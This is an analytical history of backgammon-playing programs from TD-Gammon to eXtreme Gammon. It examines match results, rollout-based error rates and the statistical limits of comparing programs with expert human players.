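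A series this short can reveal only large differences in skill. Over 51 games, two standard deviations come to 43 points, or 0.84 points per game (ppg). The 1991 score is therefore compatible with TD-Gammon being anywhere from 1.09 ppg worse than its opponents to 0.59 ppg better. This suggests that it was better than most commercial programs of the time, which lost well over 1 ppg to world-class players, but does not show whether it was as good as its opponents.

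Combining the series helps only a little. TD-Gammon lost 29 points over 229 games, an average of 0.13 per game, with a margin of error of about 0.40, and the average mixes four versions of different strength. An equal player would lose all four series only one time in 16. This is slight evidence that the people were better, though it comes partly from the earlier versions, which were probably weaker than their opponents.

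Two other contests are harder to use as evidence. *TD-Gammon* lists a 25-point match that version 3.0 won in 1995 against Neil Kazaross, the leading player on the American tournament circuit the year before, but gives neither a score nor a source. A single win would be weak evidence anyway, since a program equal to Kazaross would win 50% of the time, only 1.25 times as often as a program with a 40% chance. USBGF's *American Backgammon Hall of Fame* credits Davis with beating TD-Gammon in 1997 as well as 1998, also without a score.

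### What the rollouts found

A better comparison comes from rolling out the decisions in the games to estimate how much each side gave up through errors. *TD-Gammon*, which draws on a draft article by Tesauro, gives these losses for two of the series, in points per game:

| Series | Decisions | TD-Gammon's loss | Opponent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertie, 1993 | Checker play | 0.163 | 0.188 |
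| Robertie, 1993 | Doubling | 0.013 | 0.081 |
| Robertie, 1993 | Both | 0.176 | 0.269 |
| Davis, 1998 | Checker play | 0.050 | 0.183 |

On these figures TD-Gammon was better than Robertie by 0.093 ppg. With average luck it would have finished 40 × 0.093 = 3.7 points ahead, but it finished one point behind. The difference of nearly 5 points was due to luck and is only a quarter of a standard deviation for a 40-game series. A player with this edge would lose 42% of such series and would need about 4,200 games for the expected lead to reach two standard deviations.

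The gap was wider in 1998, when TD-Gammon's checker play was better than Davis's by 0.133 points per game, or about 13 points over 100 games. A player with that advantage and equal doubling skill would still lose a 100-game series about a third of the time.

The two players' doubling was not equal, however. In game 16 TD-Gammon wrongly redoubled to 8, then lost a gammon worth 32 points. A gammon with the cube at 8 is worth only 16 points, so Davis must have redoubled to 16. Over the other 99 games, TD-Gammon finished 24 points ahead.

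TD-Gammon's 32-point loss, and with it the series, cannot be attributed to the redouble alone, because the loss also reflects everything that happened afterwards. Tesauro estimated that the redouble gave up about 0.9 points of equity. The stake before the redouble was 4, so if the 0.9 is a multiple of that stake, the expected loss was about 3.6 points. The rest came from bad dice and any later errors. Subtracting 3.6 from TD-Gammon's 13-point advantage in checker play still leaves it about 10 points ahead, before allowing for the other doubling decisions on both sides.

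That single game also shows the limits of the 3√N rule, which is based on squared results averaging 9, or a total of 900 over 100 games. One 32-point result alone adds 1,024. The uncertainty in a series with such a game is therefore larger than the 30 points in the table, and the final score is even weaker evidence.

### Who judged the errors

These figures suggest that the program was already the stronger player and that luck hid this. That conclusion depends on how reliable the rollouts were, and *TD-Gammon* does not identify the program that ran them, which could have been TD-Gammon itself. In 1995 Tesauro wrote that experts generally considered TD-Gammon's rollouts the most reliable way to analyse checker plays, and he used them to check the program's own choices.

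A rollout is a fairer test of a play than the program's own evaluation, because it counts the wins and gammons that occur when the program plays the position out. But the program still makes the moves for both sides. If it plays a certain kind of position badly, its rollouts will undervalue plays that lead there, and a person who correctly chooses such a play will appear to have made an error.

Bower crudely guessed that this bias made another program look better by about 0.0005 points per move in rollouts by Snowie. If a game has about 50 moves, counting both sides, that is 0.025 ppg. This equals the whole difference between Robertie and TD-Gammon in checker play, so the 1993 analysis is poor evidence that the program moved its checkers better than he did. The bias could be larger when a program judges itself, but it would have to be more than five times Bower's guess to account for the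 difference in checker play between Davis and TD-Gammon.

Nearly three-quarters of TD-Gammon's advantage over Robertie came from doubling, even though the network had learned without the cube and used a formula for doubling decisions. *The neural net backgammon programs* reports that Woolsey also found the program accepted too many doubles in certain types of positions because it underestimated its chance of losing a gammon. If TD-Gammon did run the rollouts, the results may partly reflect the same weakness. Tesauro acknowledged that rollouts by intermediate programs were less reliable for doubling than for checker play, but said experts trusted TD-Gammon's for both.

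Some of Robertie's doubling errors may also have been deliberate. Bower pointed out that a player may double a little too early in the hope that the opponent will wrongly concede. A rollout counts this as an error even if it was a good gamble against that opponent, because it compares the double with correct play by both sides.

Chance affects error counts too, since some games pose harder problems than others, but much less than it affects the score. Bower measured how much errors varied from move to move in his own matches against JellyFish, after leaving out the matches with the largest error rates. If Robertie's errors varied like Bower's, and TD-Gammon's like JellyFish's, the difference between their losses from errors over 40 games would have a standard error of about 0.03 ppg, compared with an observed difference of 0.093. Over the 100 games against Davis, the standard error would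 be about 0.02, compared with a difference of 0.133. This calculation is rough, but it shows why analysts can get a clear result by counting errors even when the score of the same games is inconclusive.

The two analyses are also consistent with each other. Robertie and Davis lost almost the same amount through checker play, 0.188 and 0.183 points per game, while TD-Gammon's loss fell from 0.163 to 0.050. Between the two series, Tesauro had enlarged the network, trained it for longer and added a third ply of search. If his estimate of the third ply's value is right, that change alone would account for about two-thirds of the improvement.

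The 1998 analysis is weakened by its published figures, which leave out doubling apart from the one blunder. To cancel its advantage in checker play, TD-Gammon would have had to lose about 13 points more than Davis through doubling errors. The redouble in game 16 accounts for at most about 4 of those. Version 2.1 had lost only 1.3 points per 100 games through doubling against Robertie, so a further loss of 9 or 10 points seems unlikely. TD-Gammon was probably better than Davis in 1998. It may have been slightly better than Robertie in 1993, but that evidence depends too heavily on the unknown judge to settle the question.

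### Was Davis the world champion?

Many accounts of the 1998 series call Davis the world champion, but he is not in the list of winners in *Who Are the Best Players in the World?*, which names every champion from 1972 on. The list has Jerry Grandell of Sweden as champion in 1997 and Michael Meyburg of Germany in 1998. One of the accounts that call Davis the champion is the entry *TD-Gammon* in an encyclopedia of machine learning, which doesn't give his name.

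He had won the World Cup in 1996, and the similar name probably explains the confusion. The Gammon Press' *Memories of Malcolm* (2020), written after his death, calls that victory the capstone of his tournament career and mentions no world title.

The mistake is less serious than it might seem, because the World Cup was a better test of skill than the World Championship. Each World Cup round was a best-of-five series of long matches, whereas a player could win the World Championship by winning one match per round. Davis also appeared on every edition of the Giants of Backgammon, a list that top players and tournament directors vote on every two years. He was a strong opponent for TD-Gammon, though the voters in 1997 put Snellings, Mike Senkiewicz and Nack Ballard in the top three.

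### The experts' verdicts

Robertie and Woolsey both judged the program by its moves as well as its results. After reviewing his 31 games in 1991, Robertie estimated that a world-class player would beat version 1.0 by 0.20 to 0.25 ppg. The actual margin over all 51 games was 0.25 ppg, but luck played such a large part that this agreement confirms very little.

Tesauro set out how other programs compared on Robertie's scale:

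| Program | Expected result against world-class players, in ppg |
|---|---|
| Most commercial programs | worse than −1 |
| Best earlier commercial program | −0.66 |
| BKG | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | −0.20 to −0.25 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | within a few hundredths of 0 |

By this estimate, BKG in 1979 was much closer in strength to TD-Gammon 1.0 than to the programs sold in shops. Robertie thought version 1.0 could have a decent chance of winning the open division of a local or regional tournament.

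He thought much more highly of version 2.1. He thought its play was still very slightly below that of the best people, with minor errors in endgames and doubling. But he would have made it the favourite against anyone in a long session for money, because even the best players eventually get tired or careless. He also thought it had found new strategies, in at least a few cases, that improved on the way top players usually played.

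Woolsey was ranked fifth in the world in 1992 and third by the time Tesauro wrote his 1995 article. He analysed TD-Gammon's games, using rollouts for all the difficult plays, and concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his own. The weaknesses he found were in technical positions. He called its judgement "nothing short of phenomenal" in complicated positions, where a player has to weigh a bold play against a safe one.

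Chess programs had the opposite strengths. They were very good at calculating variations and weak in quiet positions with no clear plan. Woolsey attributed the difference to how TD-Gammon had learned, by playing far more games than any person could and connecting its choices with their results more accurately and without emotion.

These opinions are useful because they don't depend on who won. But Woolsey's was not independent of computers, because he relied on rollouts to check the plays. Not all the experts agreed. Bower recalled that people had greeted TD-Gammon's early results with scepticism, and that many leading tournament players were still sceptical about neural-network programs in 1997. Few of them could examine TD-Gammon themselves. IBM did not release it to the public until 1995, when it included a version with its OS/2 Warp operating system that could only play games.

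An early worry about self-play was that a program trained this way would be unable to cope with unconventional tactics. Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, quoted Tesauro as saying that TD-Gammon did very well against all kinds of strategies, apparently because of the variety the dice brought to its training. In the same article, the software developer Brian Sheppard, who was working on his own backgammon program, said that some situations still never arise when a program plays only against itself, and that a human expert could regularly steer the game into them.

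The Davis series is a partial test of Sheppard's argument. Davis had played TD-Gammon in 1991, and again in 1997 if USBGF is right, so he could have learned its weaknesses. The analysis would have included any awkward positions he created, and the program still lost much less through checker play than he did. But if TD-Gammon ran the rollouts, they might have missed its mistakes in those positions.

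### From slotting to splitting

The program also changed how people played. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point, a play called slotting. The 5-point is one of the most valuable points to hold, and a player who slots it hopes to cover the lone checker with a second one on the next turn.

The opponent's two rear checkers are four steps away from the blot and can hit it with any 4, 3-1, 2-2 or 1-1, which make up 15 of the 36 rolls. If the blot is hit, the player loses the 20 steps it has travelled. The alternative is to split, using the 1 to move one of the player's own rear checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point. Both rear checkers are then blots, but they have travelled only one or two steps, so the player loses little ground if one is hit. The split also gives them more ways to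 make a safe point further forward.

In 1992 Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*. It included a rollout by the program in which splitting came out ahead for these rolls. A few top players tried splitting and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. Tesauro reported that by 1995 splitting was the near-universal choice and slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

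Those successes helped spread the split, but they could not have shown that it was better. If the split gains 0.02 points each time, a player would need to use it in about 90,000 games before the expected gain reached two standard deviations. The case for it therefore rested mainly on TD-Gammon's rollouts, and for one of the three rolls, an opening 2-1, that case was less decisive than it first seemed. *TD-Gammon* notes that the slot reappeared for that roll in 2006.

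Tesauro's other example came from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He made his 4-point with two of the 4s, hitting a blot there, and used the other two to move a pair of checkers from his 11-point to his 7-point to block his opponent. The commentators, Goulding, Robertie and Ballard, all approved of the play.

TD-Gammon also hit, but it used the other two 4s to move two rear checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. This went against conventional thinking, because players considered the 21-point a better defensive point than the 17-point, and the 7-point a better block than the 11-point. In the program's rollout, its own play scored better by nearly a tenth of a point. Tesauro wrote that most experts were willing to accept the result, and that the 17-point seemed much better than people had realised.

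This example is weaker evidence than the opening rolls because TD-Gammon evaluated its own play, in a complicated position with a lot of contact between the sides. Tesauro said that rollouts by intermediate programs were most trustworthy in normal positions without too much contact, although he considered TD-Gammon strong enough for experts to trust it in almost any position.

Both examples show that TD-Gammon had learned to do more than reproduce expert opinion. Neurogammon had learned from Tesauro's choices and could not have been expected to reject a play that nearly all experts made. TD-Gammon rejected some such plays, and leading players who examined its rollouts changed how they played.

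### Tesauro's claim of 2002

Tesauro's assessment of TD-Gammon rose as the program improved. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (1994), he described the latest version as extremely close to the best human players. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), he wrote that TD-Gammon rivalled human experts without lookahead and surpassed the best of them with a shallow search. He added that at least two other neural-network programs also seemed capable of superhuman play.

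The 1998 series supports the first half of that claim better than the score suggests, but it compares TD-Gammon only with Davis, and other players may have made fewer errors than he did. To match TD-Gammon's checker play, though, a player would have had to lose only 27% as much equity through errors as Davis did.

Error rates from a few years later suggest that nobody was that far ahead of the other experts. Bower reported figures from a German list of players whose matches had been analysed with Snowie. Seventeen leading players, including Robertie, Magriel, Ballard and Grandell, lost an average of 3.93 thousandths of a point per move. The best of them, Dirk Schiemann, averaged 2.93, about 75% of the group's rate. If Davis was roughly typical of these players, even someone with 75% of his error rate would have lost about 0.137 ppg through checker play, compared with TD-Gammon's 0.050. The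 comparison is approximate because Snowie's figures include doubling errors, but the gap is large enough to make Tesauro's claim plausible for checker play. The published figures from 1998 cannot support his claim for doubling.

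## JellyFish and Snowie: programs anyone could buy, 1994 to 2002

Few players could study TD-Gammon themselves, and the first program of this kind that most of them used was JellyFish, which the Norwegian statistician Fredrik Dahl wrote for home computers. Snowie, by Olivier Egger and his colleagues in Switzerland, followed in 1998. It could grade every decision in a match, and its grades suggested that both programs made smaller errors than the best human players.

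### JellyFish and its first reviews

JellyFish was sold in two parts, at $110 each. The Tutor, which played and commented on the user's moves, came out in December 1994, and the Analyzer, which added rollouts, followed in early 1995. John Bazigos, who had tested the program for Dahl, gave these dates in a review he posted in reply to Pedersen (1995) in the newsgroup thread *Can JellyFish really play?*. The separate releases probably explain why Bower dates JellyFish to 1994, while *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?*, a later comparison that ranks it below Snowie, gives 1995.

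Dahl trained JellyFish's neural networks by self-play, as Tesauro had done. At level 5 the program evaluated each play without looking ahead, and at level 6 it looked one turn ahead, which Tesauro called 2-ply. Level 6 was slow on most home computers of the time. Dahl told the newsgroup that he chose the name because the program had about as few brain cells as a jellyfish, and because he liked the idea of a lower life form eating all the weak programs with boastful names.

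Kit Woolsey, another of Dahl's testers, had compared JellyFish and TD-Gammon on hundreds of positions. He thought JellyFish at level 6 was as good as TD-Gammon and perhaps slightly better, though level 5 was definitely weaker. Bazigos called JellyFish world-class, but Robertie wrote in the January–February 1995 issue of *Inside Backgammon* that it was the strongest program on sale, though weaker than TD-Gammon and "not a world-class opponent".

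Another contributor to the thread had overheard one of Robertie's examples, a back game in which JellyFish would double and rate conceding as the opponent's correct reply. Robertie thought the position was clearly too weak to double. Woolsey accepted the example. He rated TD-Gammon better at back games and at battles between two blockades, and JellyFish better at attacking and at most choices between a bold play and a safe one. He and Robertie seem to have disagreed more about how much JellyFish's faults mattered than about what they were.

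The sellers claimed only that a top human would hardly win more than 55% of the time against level 5, according to *Jelly Fish Analyzer 3.5*, a shop's description of a later version. If that means 55% of the points, the human would lead by 10% of the points at stake. Stig Eide had JellyFish play 1,000 money games against itself, and the winner scored an average of 2.3 points, according to figures quoted by Woolsey (1995) in *1000 Jellyfishgames*. A 10% lead is then 0.23 points per game (ppg), about the margin by which Robertie had expected a world-class player to beat TD-Gammon 1.0.

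Dahl improved the program quickly. Version 2, released in 1996, added a level 7 that looked two turns ahead. Chris Bray (1997), in his *Backgammon* column for *The Independent*, reported that version 3.0 was faster and better at back games, and that people could download a version without the analysis tools for $30. Bower's results suggest that version 2 was stronger than version 1. He lost 0.13 points per game over 1,620 games against version 1 and 0.40 over 820 games against version 2. The difference of 0.27 is about twice its standard error.

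Harald Wittmann, a computer science student in Bavaria, also copied Tesauro's method, writing a program called Mloner after reading about TD-Gammon. *Computers Battle it Out* (1996), an article in an Indiana backgammon club's newsletter, describes 300 five-point matches between Mloner and JellyFish. Wittmann and Dahl soon realised that a few hundred matches were too few to show which program was better. Over 300 matches, luck gives the win rate a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, so a program would have to win about 56% of them to rule out chance. Dahl also kept changing JellyFish's settings, and an error made it double too late in 80 of the last 100 matches.

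Both programs played people on the First Internet Backgammon Server (FIBS), which rated players by their results. JellyFish, playing at level 5, ranked 38th of about 1,700 players in December 1994. It ranked third in December 1997. The ratings are only a rough guide to strength. Bower believed that even an experienced player's rating could swing by 100 points through luck. Some people also abandoned matches they were about to lose, which protected their own ratings and deprived their opponents of points. David Montgomery suspected that they did this more often against programs, and Bower found that plausible, partly because they were less likely to face a complaint.

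### Texas, 1997

In 1997 Malcolm Davis arranged a longer test in Texas, pitting JellyFish 3.0 against two of the world's best players, Mike Senkiewicz and Nack Ballard, who had come second and third in that year's Giants of Backgammon vote. Each man separately played 300 money games against the program. Both staked their own money, and Harvey Huie put up the stakes for JellyFish. People rolled real dice, so nobody had to trust the program's random numbers.

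JellyFish beat Senkiewicz by 58 points and lost to Ballard by 58. By the rule that luck has a standard deviation of 3√N points over N games,

3 × √300 = 52, and 58 / 52 = 1.1.

Each result was therefore about 1.1 standard deviations from a tie. Two equal players would finish at least 58 points apart in about a quarter of such series. Dahl pointed out that a 58-point win over 300 games was not enough to show that JellyFish was the better player. Ballard's win over JellyFish was also not enough to show that Ballard was better.

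Eide's 1,000 games can be used to check the rule. Their variance was 8.33, which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points for one game and 50 points for 300 games, so 58 points is 1.2 standard deviations.

Bower wrote in his 2001 article that the contest had 300 games against each player, but in a 1999 article for GammOnLine he wrote that there were 200. If the 1999 figure is right, 58 points is 1.4 standard deviations, which is still weak evidence of a difference.

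Taken together, the two series were a tie over 600 games, with a margin of error of

2 × 3 / √600 = 0.24 ppg.

This was a better test than TD-Gammon's four series, which had a combined margin of 0.40. Ballard and Senkiewicz were probably within 0.25 ppg of JellyFish on average. Either side may still have had a smaller advantage, because establishing an edge of 0.1 ppg would take twelve series as long as one of these.

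### Snowie and the grading of whole matches

Snowie used seven neural networks and a separate procedure to choose which one evaluated a position. According to the makers' account, quoted by Silver (2006), in *The story of Snowie's AI*, they first called it Snow White, after the story with seven dwarfs, and changed the name for copyright reasons. Snowie cost $299, according to Bray's column of August 1998. By then it was the top-ranked player on FIBS. It could look as far ahead as JellyFish's level 7, and it had a database for bearing off, where JellyFish still made mistakes.

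The first three versions used the same networks. Version 3, which came out in early 2000, added better estimates of the value of owning the doubling cube. The makers reported that this improved its play and its measurement of errors.

Larry Strommen, a player from Indiana, asked Egger and Dahl to agree on a way for the two programs to play each other automatically, but neither was interested. Automatic play would have allowed hundreds of matches in about a week.

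Snowie's most important feature for comparing people with programs was its match analysis. A user could load a match from a server, from JellyFish or from a handwritten record. Snowie then used its evaluation, rollouts or both to compare each decision with the one it rated best, and reported each player's average error rate. Analyzing a match without rollouts took 15 to 30 minutes, according to *When God is Wrong* (Woolsey, 2001).

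By 1999, Bower had played 54 seven-point matches against JellyFish 3.0 and lost the series 28–26. By Snowie's estimate, the luckier player won 52 of the matches, and Bower's error rate was four times JellyFish's, 8.33 against 2.05 on the scale he was using then. The score alone would suggest two equal players, since luck has a standard deviation of nearly four wins over 54 matches.

Grading also changed some people's reputations. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Davis preferred a more balanced style than was fashionable, so players for a time dismissed his tournament wins as luck. The Gammon Press credits JellyFish and Snowie with helping players see that he had been on the right track.

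### Bower's comparison of 2001

By 2001 Bower could compare programs and people by their error rates. His figures for people came from Harald Johanni, editor of the German *Backgammon Magazin*, who used Snowie to rate leading players from recorded matches. The error rates below are in thousandths of a point per move, counting the moves of both sides, as Snowie did.

| Player | Sample | Error rate | 95% margin |
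|---|---|---|---|
| JellyFish 3.0 | 81 matches against Bower | 1.50 | ±0.14 |
| Bower | the same 81 matches | 5.04 | ±0.35 |
| Snowie 3.2 | one 19-point match against Bower | 1.75 | ±0.71 |
| JellyFish 3.0 | Snowie's decisions in that match | 2.53 | ±0.71 |
| JellyFish 3.0 | three 7-point matches against Bower | 1.16 | ±0.69 |
| Snowie 3.2 | JellyFish's decisions in those matches | 0.67 | ±0.69 |
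| Dirk Schiemann, the best-rated person | 17 matches | 2.93 | not given |
| 17 leading players | 327 matches | 3.93 | ±0.15 |

Bower had each program choose a play in positions the other had faced, which corrects for some matches being harder than others. Snowie had the lower error rate both times, but its own rollouts determined which plays counted as correct, so the comparison is a poor way to rank the two programs.

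The comparison with people is clearer. JellyFish's error rate was 1.50, less than 40% of the leading players' average and about half of Schiemann's 2.93. Bower gave no margin of error for Schiemann, but it would be about 0.75 if Schiemann's errors varied as much as Bower's and his matches were no longer than Bower's seven-point ones. Subtracting that margin would still leave Schiemann's error rate at 2.18, well above JellyFish's.

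Schiemann's figure probably makes him look slightly better than he was, since the person at the top of such a list is likely to have had some easier matches than usual. Johanni's list was also far from complete and could have missed a stronger player, because he accepted only matches recorded by hand, most of them from European tournaments. *Snowie error rates versus gnubg error rates* (Zare, 2003) listed results from recent tournament matches in which many players had error rates under 3.5. The lowest was 1.56, by a player known as Falafel, whose rates in his two other listed matches were 3.17 and 4.02. A person could match the programs' average in a single good match, but nobody in Johanni's ratings came close to it over many matches.

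### A judge from the same family

Snowie, JellyFish and TD-Gammon all learned by self-play, and they tend to play alike. Snowie's grades could therefore favour JellyFish over a person.

Rollouts remove only part of this bias, since Snowie plays both sides in them. Even so, Woolsey collected positions from his own matches in which a rollout reversed Snowie's evaluation. In one, he had covered a blot on his 2-point instead of making his 3-point. Snowie's evaluation counted this as an error of 0.209, but in the rollout his play was better by 0.058. He found that Snowie was weakest at timing, or judging how long a side can wait before it has to break up a good position.

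Adding Bower's crude guess at the bias, 0.5 on this scale, raises JellyFish's rate from 1.50 to 2.00. The bias would have to be nearly three times his guess to explain the whole gap between JellyFish and Schiemann, and nearly five times to explain the gap between JellyFish and the 17 leading players.

Another difference between the two sets of ratings favoured JellyFish. Bower rolled out every decision in his 81 matches that Snowie's evaluation marked as an error of 0.03 or more, and a favourable rollout could remove the error. Johanni rolled out only errors larger than 0.1. In most of Woolsey's examples the supposed error was smaller than 0.1, so Johanni's method would still have counted it as an error.

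Bower's smaller samples avoid this problem, because he had Snowie roll out the decisions whether or not its evaluation disagreed with them. This took more than eight days for one side of the 19-point match. Combining the two samples gives JellyFish an error rate of 1.84, with a margin of about 0.5. Bower's allowance for bias raises this to 2.34, which is still lower than Schiemann's rate, though no longer decisively. The gap between JellyFish and the 17 leading players is still about 1.6.

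Snowie 4 later showed that Snowie 3's rollouts could be wrong. It came out in October 2002 with a new neural network that had taken more than two years to develop and train. In *Snowie 4*, Silver used it to recheck published matches. In a 2001 doubles final, the commentator had defended a human play that Snowie 3's rollout ranked second. Snowie 4's rollout ranked that play first by 0.024. Snowie 4 also favoured slotting with an opening 2-1, the play that experts had abandoned after TD-Gammon's rollouts.

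The new version made serious mistakes of its own. In a 2002 final in Japan, its evaluation counted a play by Frank Talbot as an error of 0.125. Talbot needed to move up one of his rear checkers, and his play left 13 rolls that would do it next turn, compared with 11 for Snowie's choice. When Silver had Snowie 4 roll the position out, Talbot's play was within 0.005 of the best and Snowie's choice was 0.084 behind. These cases prove that the bias exists, but Silver and Woolsey picked them because they were surprising, so they don't measure its average size. Woolsey found that rollouts usually confirmed his errors.

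People also make some technical errors on purpose, such as doubling slightly early against an opponent who concedes too often. In a money session that Zare analysed, the stronger player seemed to be doing this, but still had an error rate below 3.0.

This habit is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap. JellyFish's error rate was 2.00 after the allowance for bias, so about half of the leading players' errors would have to be profitable gambles. Bower thought such gambles were especially valuable in doubling, but the gap was just as large in checker play. In his 1999 figures, JellyFish's error rate for checker play was 2.15, while the best on Johanni's list at the time was 4.49.

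Another possibility Bower raised, that strong opponents create harder decisions, is more difficult to dismiss. JellyFish's error rate of 1.50 came from playing Bower, who was not among the best players. His own error rate on the 1999 scale was 38% higher against JellyFish (8.33) than in eight tournament matches on FIBS (6.05), though the sample is small. If JellyFish's rate rose by as much against stronger opponents, it would be 2.07, or 2.57 with the allowance for bias. That is close enough to Schiemann's 2.93 that the difference could be chance, but it is still far below 3.93.

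The tie in Texas is a useful check on the error rates because no program judged it. In Zare's session, the stronger player was a favourite by about 0.12 points per game over one with an error rate of 4.4. Zare put the stronger player's rate below 3.0, so the two rates differed by more than 1.4. On that scale, the gap between 2.00 and 3.93 is worth at most about 0.17 points per game. With that advantage over Ballard and Senkiewicz, JellyFish would have finished about 100 points ahead on average over the 600 games, with about a 9% chance of not finishing ahead. The tie is consistent with the error rates, but it fits better with a smaller advantage, or with opponents stronger than the average of Johanni's leading players.

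## GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon: programs stronger than any person

By 2002 JellyFish and Snowie made smaller errors than the leading players, but a generous allowance for bias could almost eliminate the difference between the programs and the best of those players. The next two programs were much more clearly ahead of people. GNU Backgammon, a free program developed by volunteers, was slightly ahead of Snowie in a 2005 comparison. eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program that Xavier Dufaure de Citres released in 2009, lost less than half as much equity through errors as Snowie did. By 2012 its best setting had a performance rating (PR) of about 0.1. The best people today average between 2 and 3.

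### What the programs added to a self-taught network

GNU Backgammon was first trained by self-play, like TD-Gammon. Its developers then selected positions, had an existing version roll each one out many times, and trained the network on the averages, which depend much less on luck than the result of one game. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) reports that the program has three small networks of about 30,000 weights each: one for races, one for positions in which the sides can still hit each other, and one for a special class of those positions that programmers call "crashed".

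Faster computers allowed deeper search, but with about 420 possible turns at each step, a program still has to discard most plays early. At its 3-ply setting, which looks two turns beyond the position after the play, eXtreme Gammon first ranks all legal plays without lookahead. It examines up to eight of them one turn deeper, and then up to four at full depth, provided they score within 0.080 of the best play.

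Sometimes this discards the best play. eXtreme Gammon's *Search interval* gives an example in which a player who has rolled a 6-2 can hit a blot or make a quieter play. After one turn of lookahead, the hit scores +0.309 and the quiet play +0.191. The gap is more than 0.080, so the program stops searching and hits. With one more turn of lookahead, the hit would have scored +0.125 and the quiet play +0.225. A rollout found the hit worse by 0.085.

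Such cases are rare. Over 11,406 games of self-play, the first version lost an average of 0.0034 points per game (ppg) by narrowing its search. Searching up to 32 plays at full depth took five times as long.

Tables replace the network in simple endings. BKG's tables gave only the average number of rolls needed to bear off, which isn't enough to work out who will win. Anthon describes two kinds of table in *GNU Backgammon Manual V1.00.0*. The first covers one side's checkers, up to fifteen on the six home points, and gives the chances of finishing in one roll, two rolls and so on for each of only 54,264 arrangements. The second covers both sides and gives exact answers, but including every pair of arrangements would take nearly three billion entries, so these tables usually stop at fewer checkers.

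For doubling decisions, both programs take estimates from a network that ignores the cube and adjust them with formulas based on Janowski's for the value of owning the cube. They also use the adjusted estimates to choose checker plays, because the cube can change which play is best. Strehl describes a play by Zdenek Zizka, one of the world's top players, that was a major error with the cube in play. Without the cube, it would have led to more wins, gammons and backgammons than the correct play, and to fewer losses of each kind.

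eXtreme Gammon's biggest addition was a small rollout during the game itself. Its XGR+ setting plays out each leading candidate 360 times, stops after seven turns, evaluates the positions it has reached and averages the results. It also subtracts the luck of the dice. A simpler setting, XGR, plays ten times as many games without that correction and stops after six turns. In a 2010 test XGR lost 27.2 points through errors and XGR+ only 16.4. The luck correction probably explains much of the difference, though XGR+ also looked ahead on its first two checker plays.

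### Depreli's comparisons

That test was one of a series by Michael Depreli, whose results appear in *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* In the first, in 2005, Snowie 3.2 and GNU Backgammon 0.12 played 500 games against each other. Several programs, including JellyFish and later versions of Snowie and GNU Backgammon, then analysed every position. In 626 positions, at least one program made a different choice that lost more than 0.029. Depreli used Snowie to roll out these positions and added up what each program's choices would have lost.

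This design removes most of the luck, because every program faces the same decisions with the same dice. It also saves time, because the thousands of positions on which the programs agree don't have to be rolled out. But if all the programs choose the same wrong play, the error isn't counted, so the totals are too low by an unknown amount.

The second study, in 2010, used 500 new games between Snowie 4 and GNU Backgammon 0.14. Four programs analysed the games at ten settings in total, and a team of volunteers used GNU Backgammon to roll out 4,903 decisions. In 2012 another team repeated the rollouts with eXtreme Gammon 2 at much stronger settings.

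| Program | 2005 study | 2010 study | 2012 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| JellyFish 3.5 | 28.7 | | |
| Snowie 4 | 12.5 | 45.0 | |
| GNU Backgammon 0.14 | 11.0 | 42.4 at 2-ply, 29.1 at 4-ply | |
| eXtreme Gammon 1, XGR+ | | 16.4 | 13.3 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, XGR++ | | | 4.2 |

Snowie 4's total more than tripled between the 2005 and 2010 studies because the studies differed, not because the program got worse. The 2005 study left out errors of 0.029 or less, while the 2010 study counted errors of any size. The 2010 study also included more programs and settings, which produced more disagreements to roll out. The two studies used different games and different programs to run the rollouts. Totals are therefore comparable only within a column.

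The 2012 column shows how much the scores depend on the reference rollouts. The play of eXtreme Gammon 1 had not changed, but its total fell from 16.4 to 13.3 when better rollouts replaced the old ones. The choices that the 2010 rollouts had marked as correct lost 6.3 points when measured against the new rollouts. Version 2 lost only 4.2 points at its best setting, so a program choosing moves during a game was apparently more accurate than the reference rollouts of two years before. However, version 2 also produced the new rollouts, so some of its own mistakes will have gone unnoticed.

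Deeper search usually helped, but in 2010 GNU Backgammon lost more points through doubling errors at 3-ply (17.8) than at 2-ply (9.2) or 4-ply (7.5). Most of the extra errors at 3-ply were doubles it should not have offered. An extra turn of lookahead changes whose roll it is when the network evaluates the position, so a small tendency to overrate the side about to roll could have shifted all the estimates in one direction. Version 1.00 largely fixed the problem.

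eXtreme Gammon's *Independent Studies* converts the 2012 totals into PRs. Its totals differ slightly from those in the other account, with 4.1 instead of 4.2 for the best setting.

| Program and setting | Total error | PR |
|---|---|---|
| eXtreme Gammon 2, XGR++ | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, XGR+ | 6.5 | 0.18 |
| GNU Backgammon 1.00, 4-ply | 12.5 | 0.35 |
| eXtreme Gammon 2, 3-ply | 16.2 | 0.45 |
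| eXtreme Gammon for phones, strongest level | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| GNU Backgammon 1.00, 2-ply | 21.0 | 0.58 |
| BGBlitz 2.8, 4-ply | 32.5 | 0.90 |
| Snowie 4, 3-ply (2010 rollouts) | 45.0 | 1.24 |

(GNU Backgammon's 2-ply is the same depth as the others' 3-ply.)

BGBlitz is a commercial program that Frank Berger has developed since 1998. Snowie's total comes from the older rollouts. If the 2012 team had regraded it, it would probably have fallen by about an eighth, as eXtreme Gammon 1's total did at the same depth. It would still be about six times the total for XGR+, a setting that also ran faster than Snowie.

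Tom Keith, who wrote up the studies, did not know whether Depreli had ever reported the score of the games. If not, he thought that was perhaps for the best, because luck would have decided the result. In a longer series between an older pairing, GNU Backgammon beat JellyFish by 0.12 points per game over 5,000 games, according to a 2005 review on the Logic Games blog. The standard deviation due to luck over that many games is about 0.04 points per game (3/√5,000), so GNU Backgammon was almost certainly stronger.

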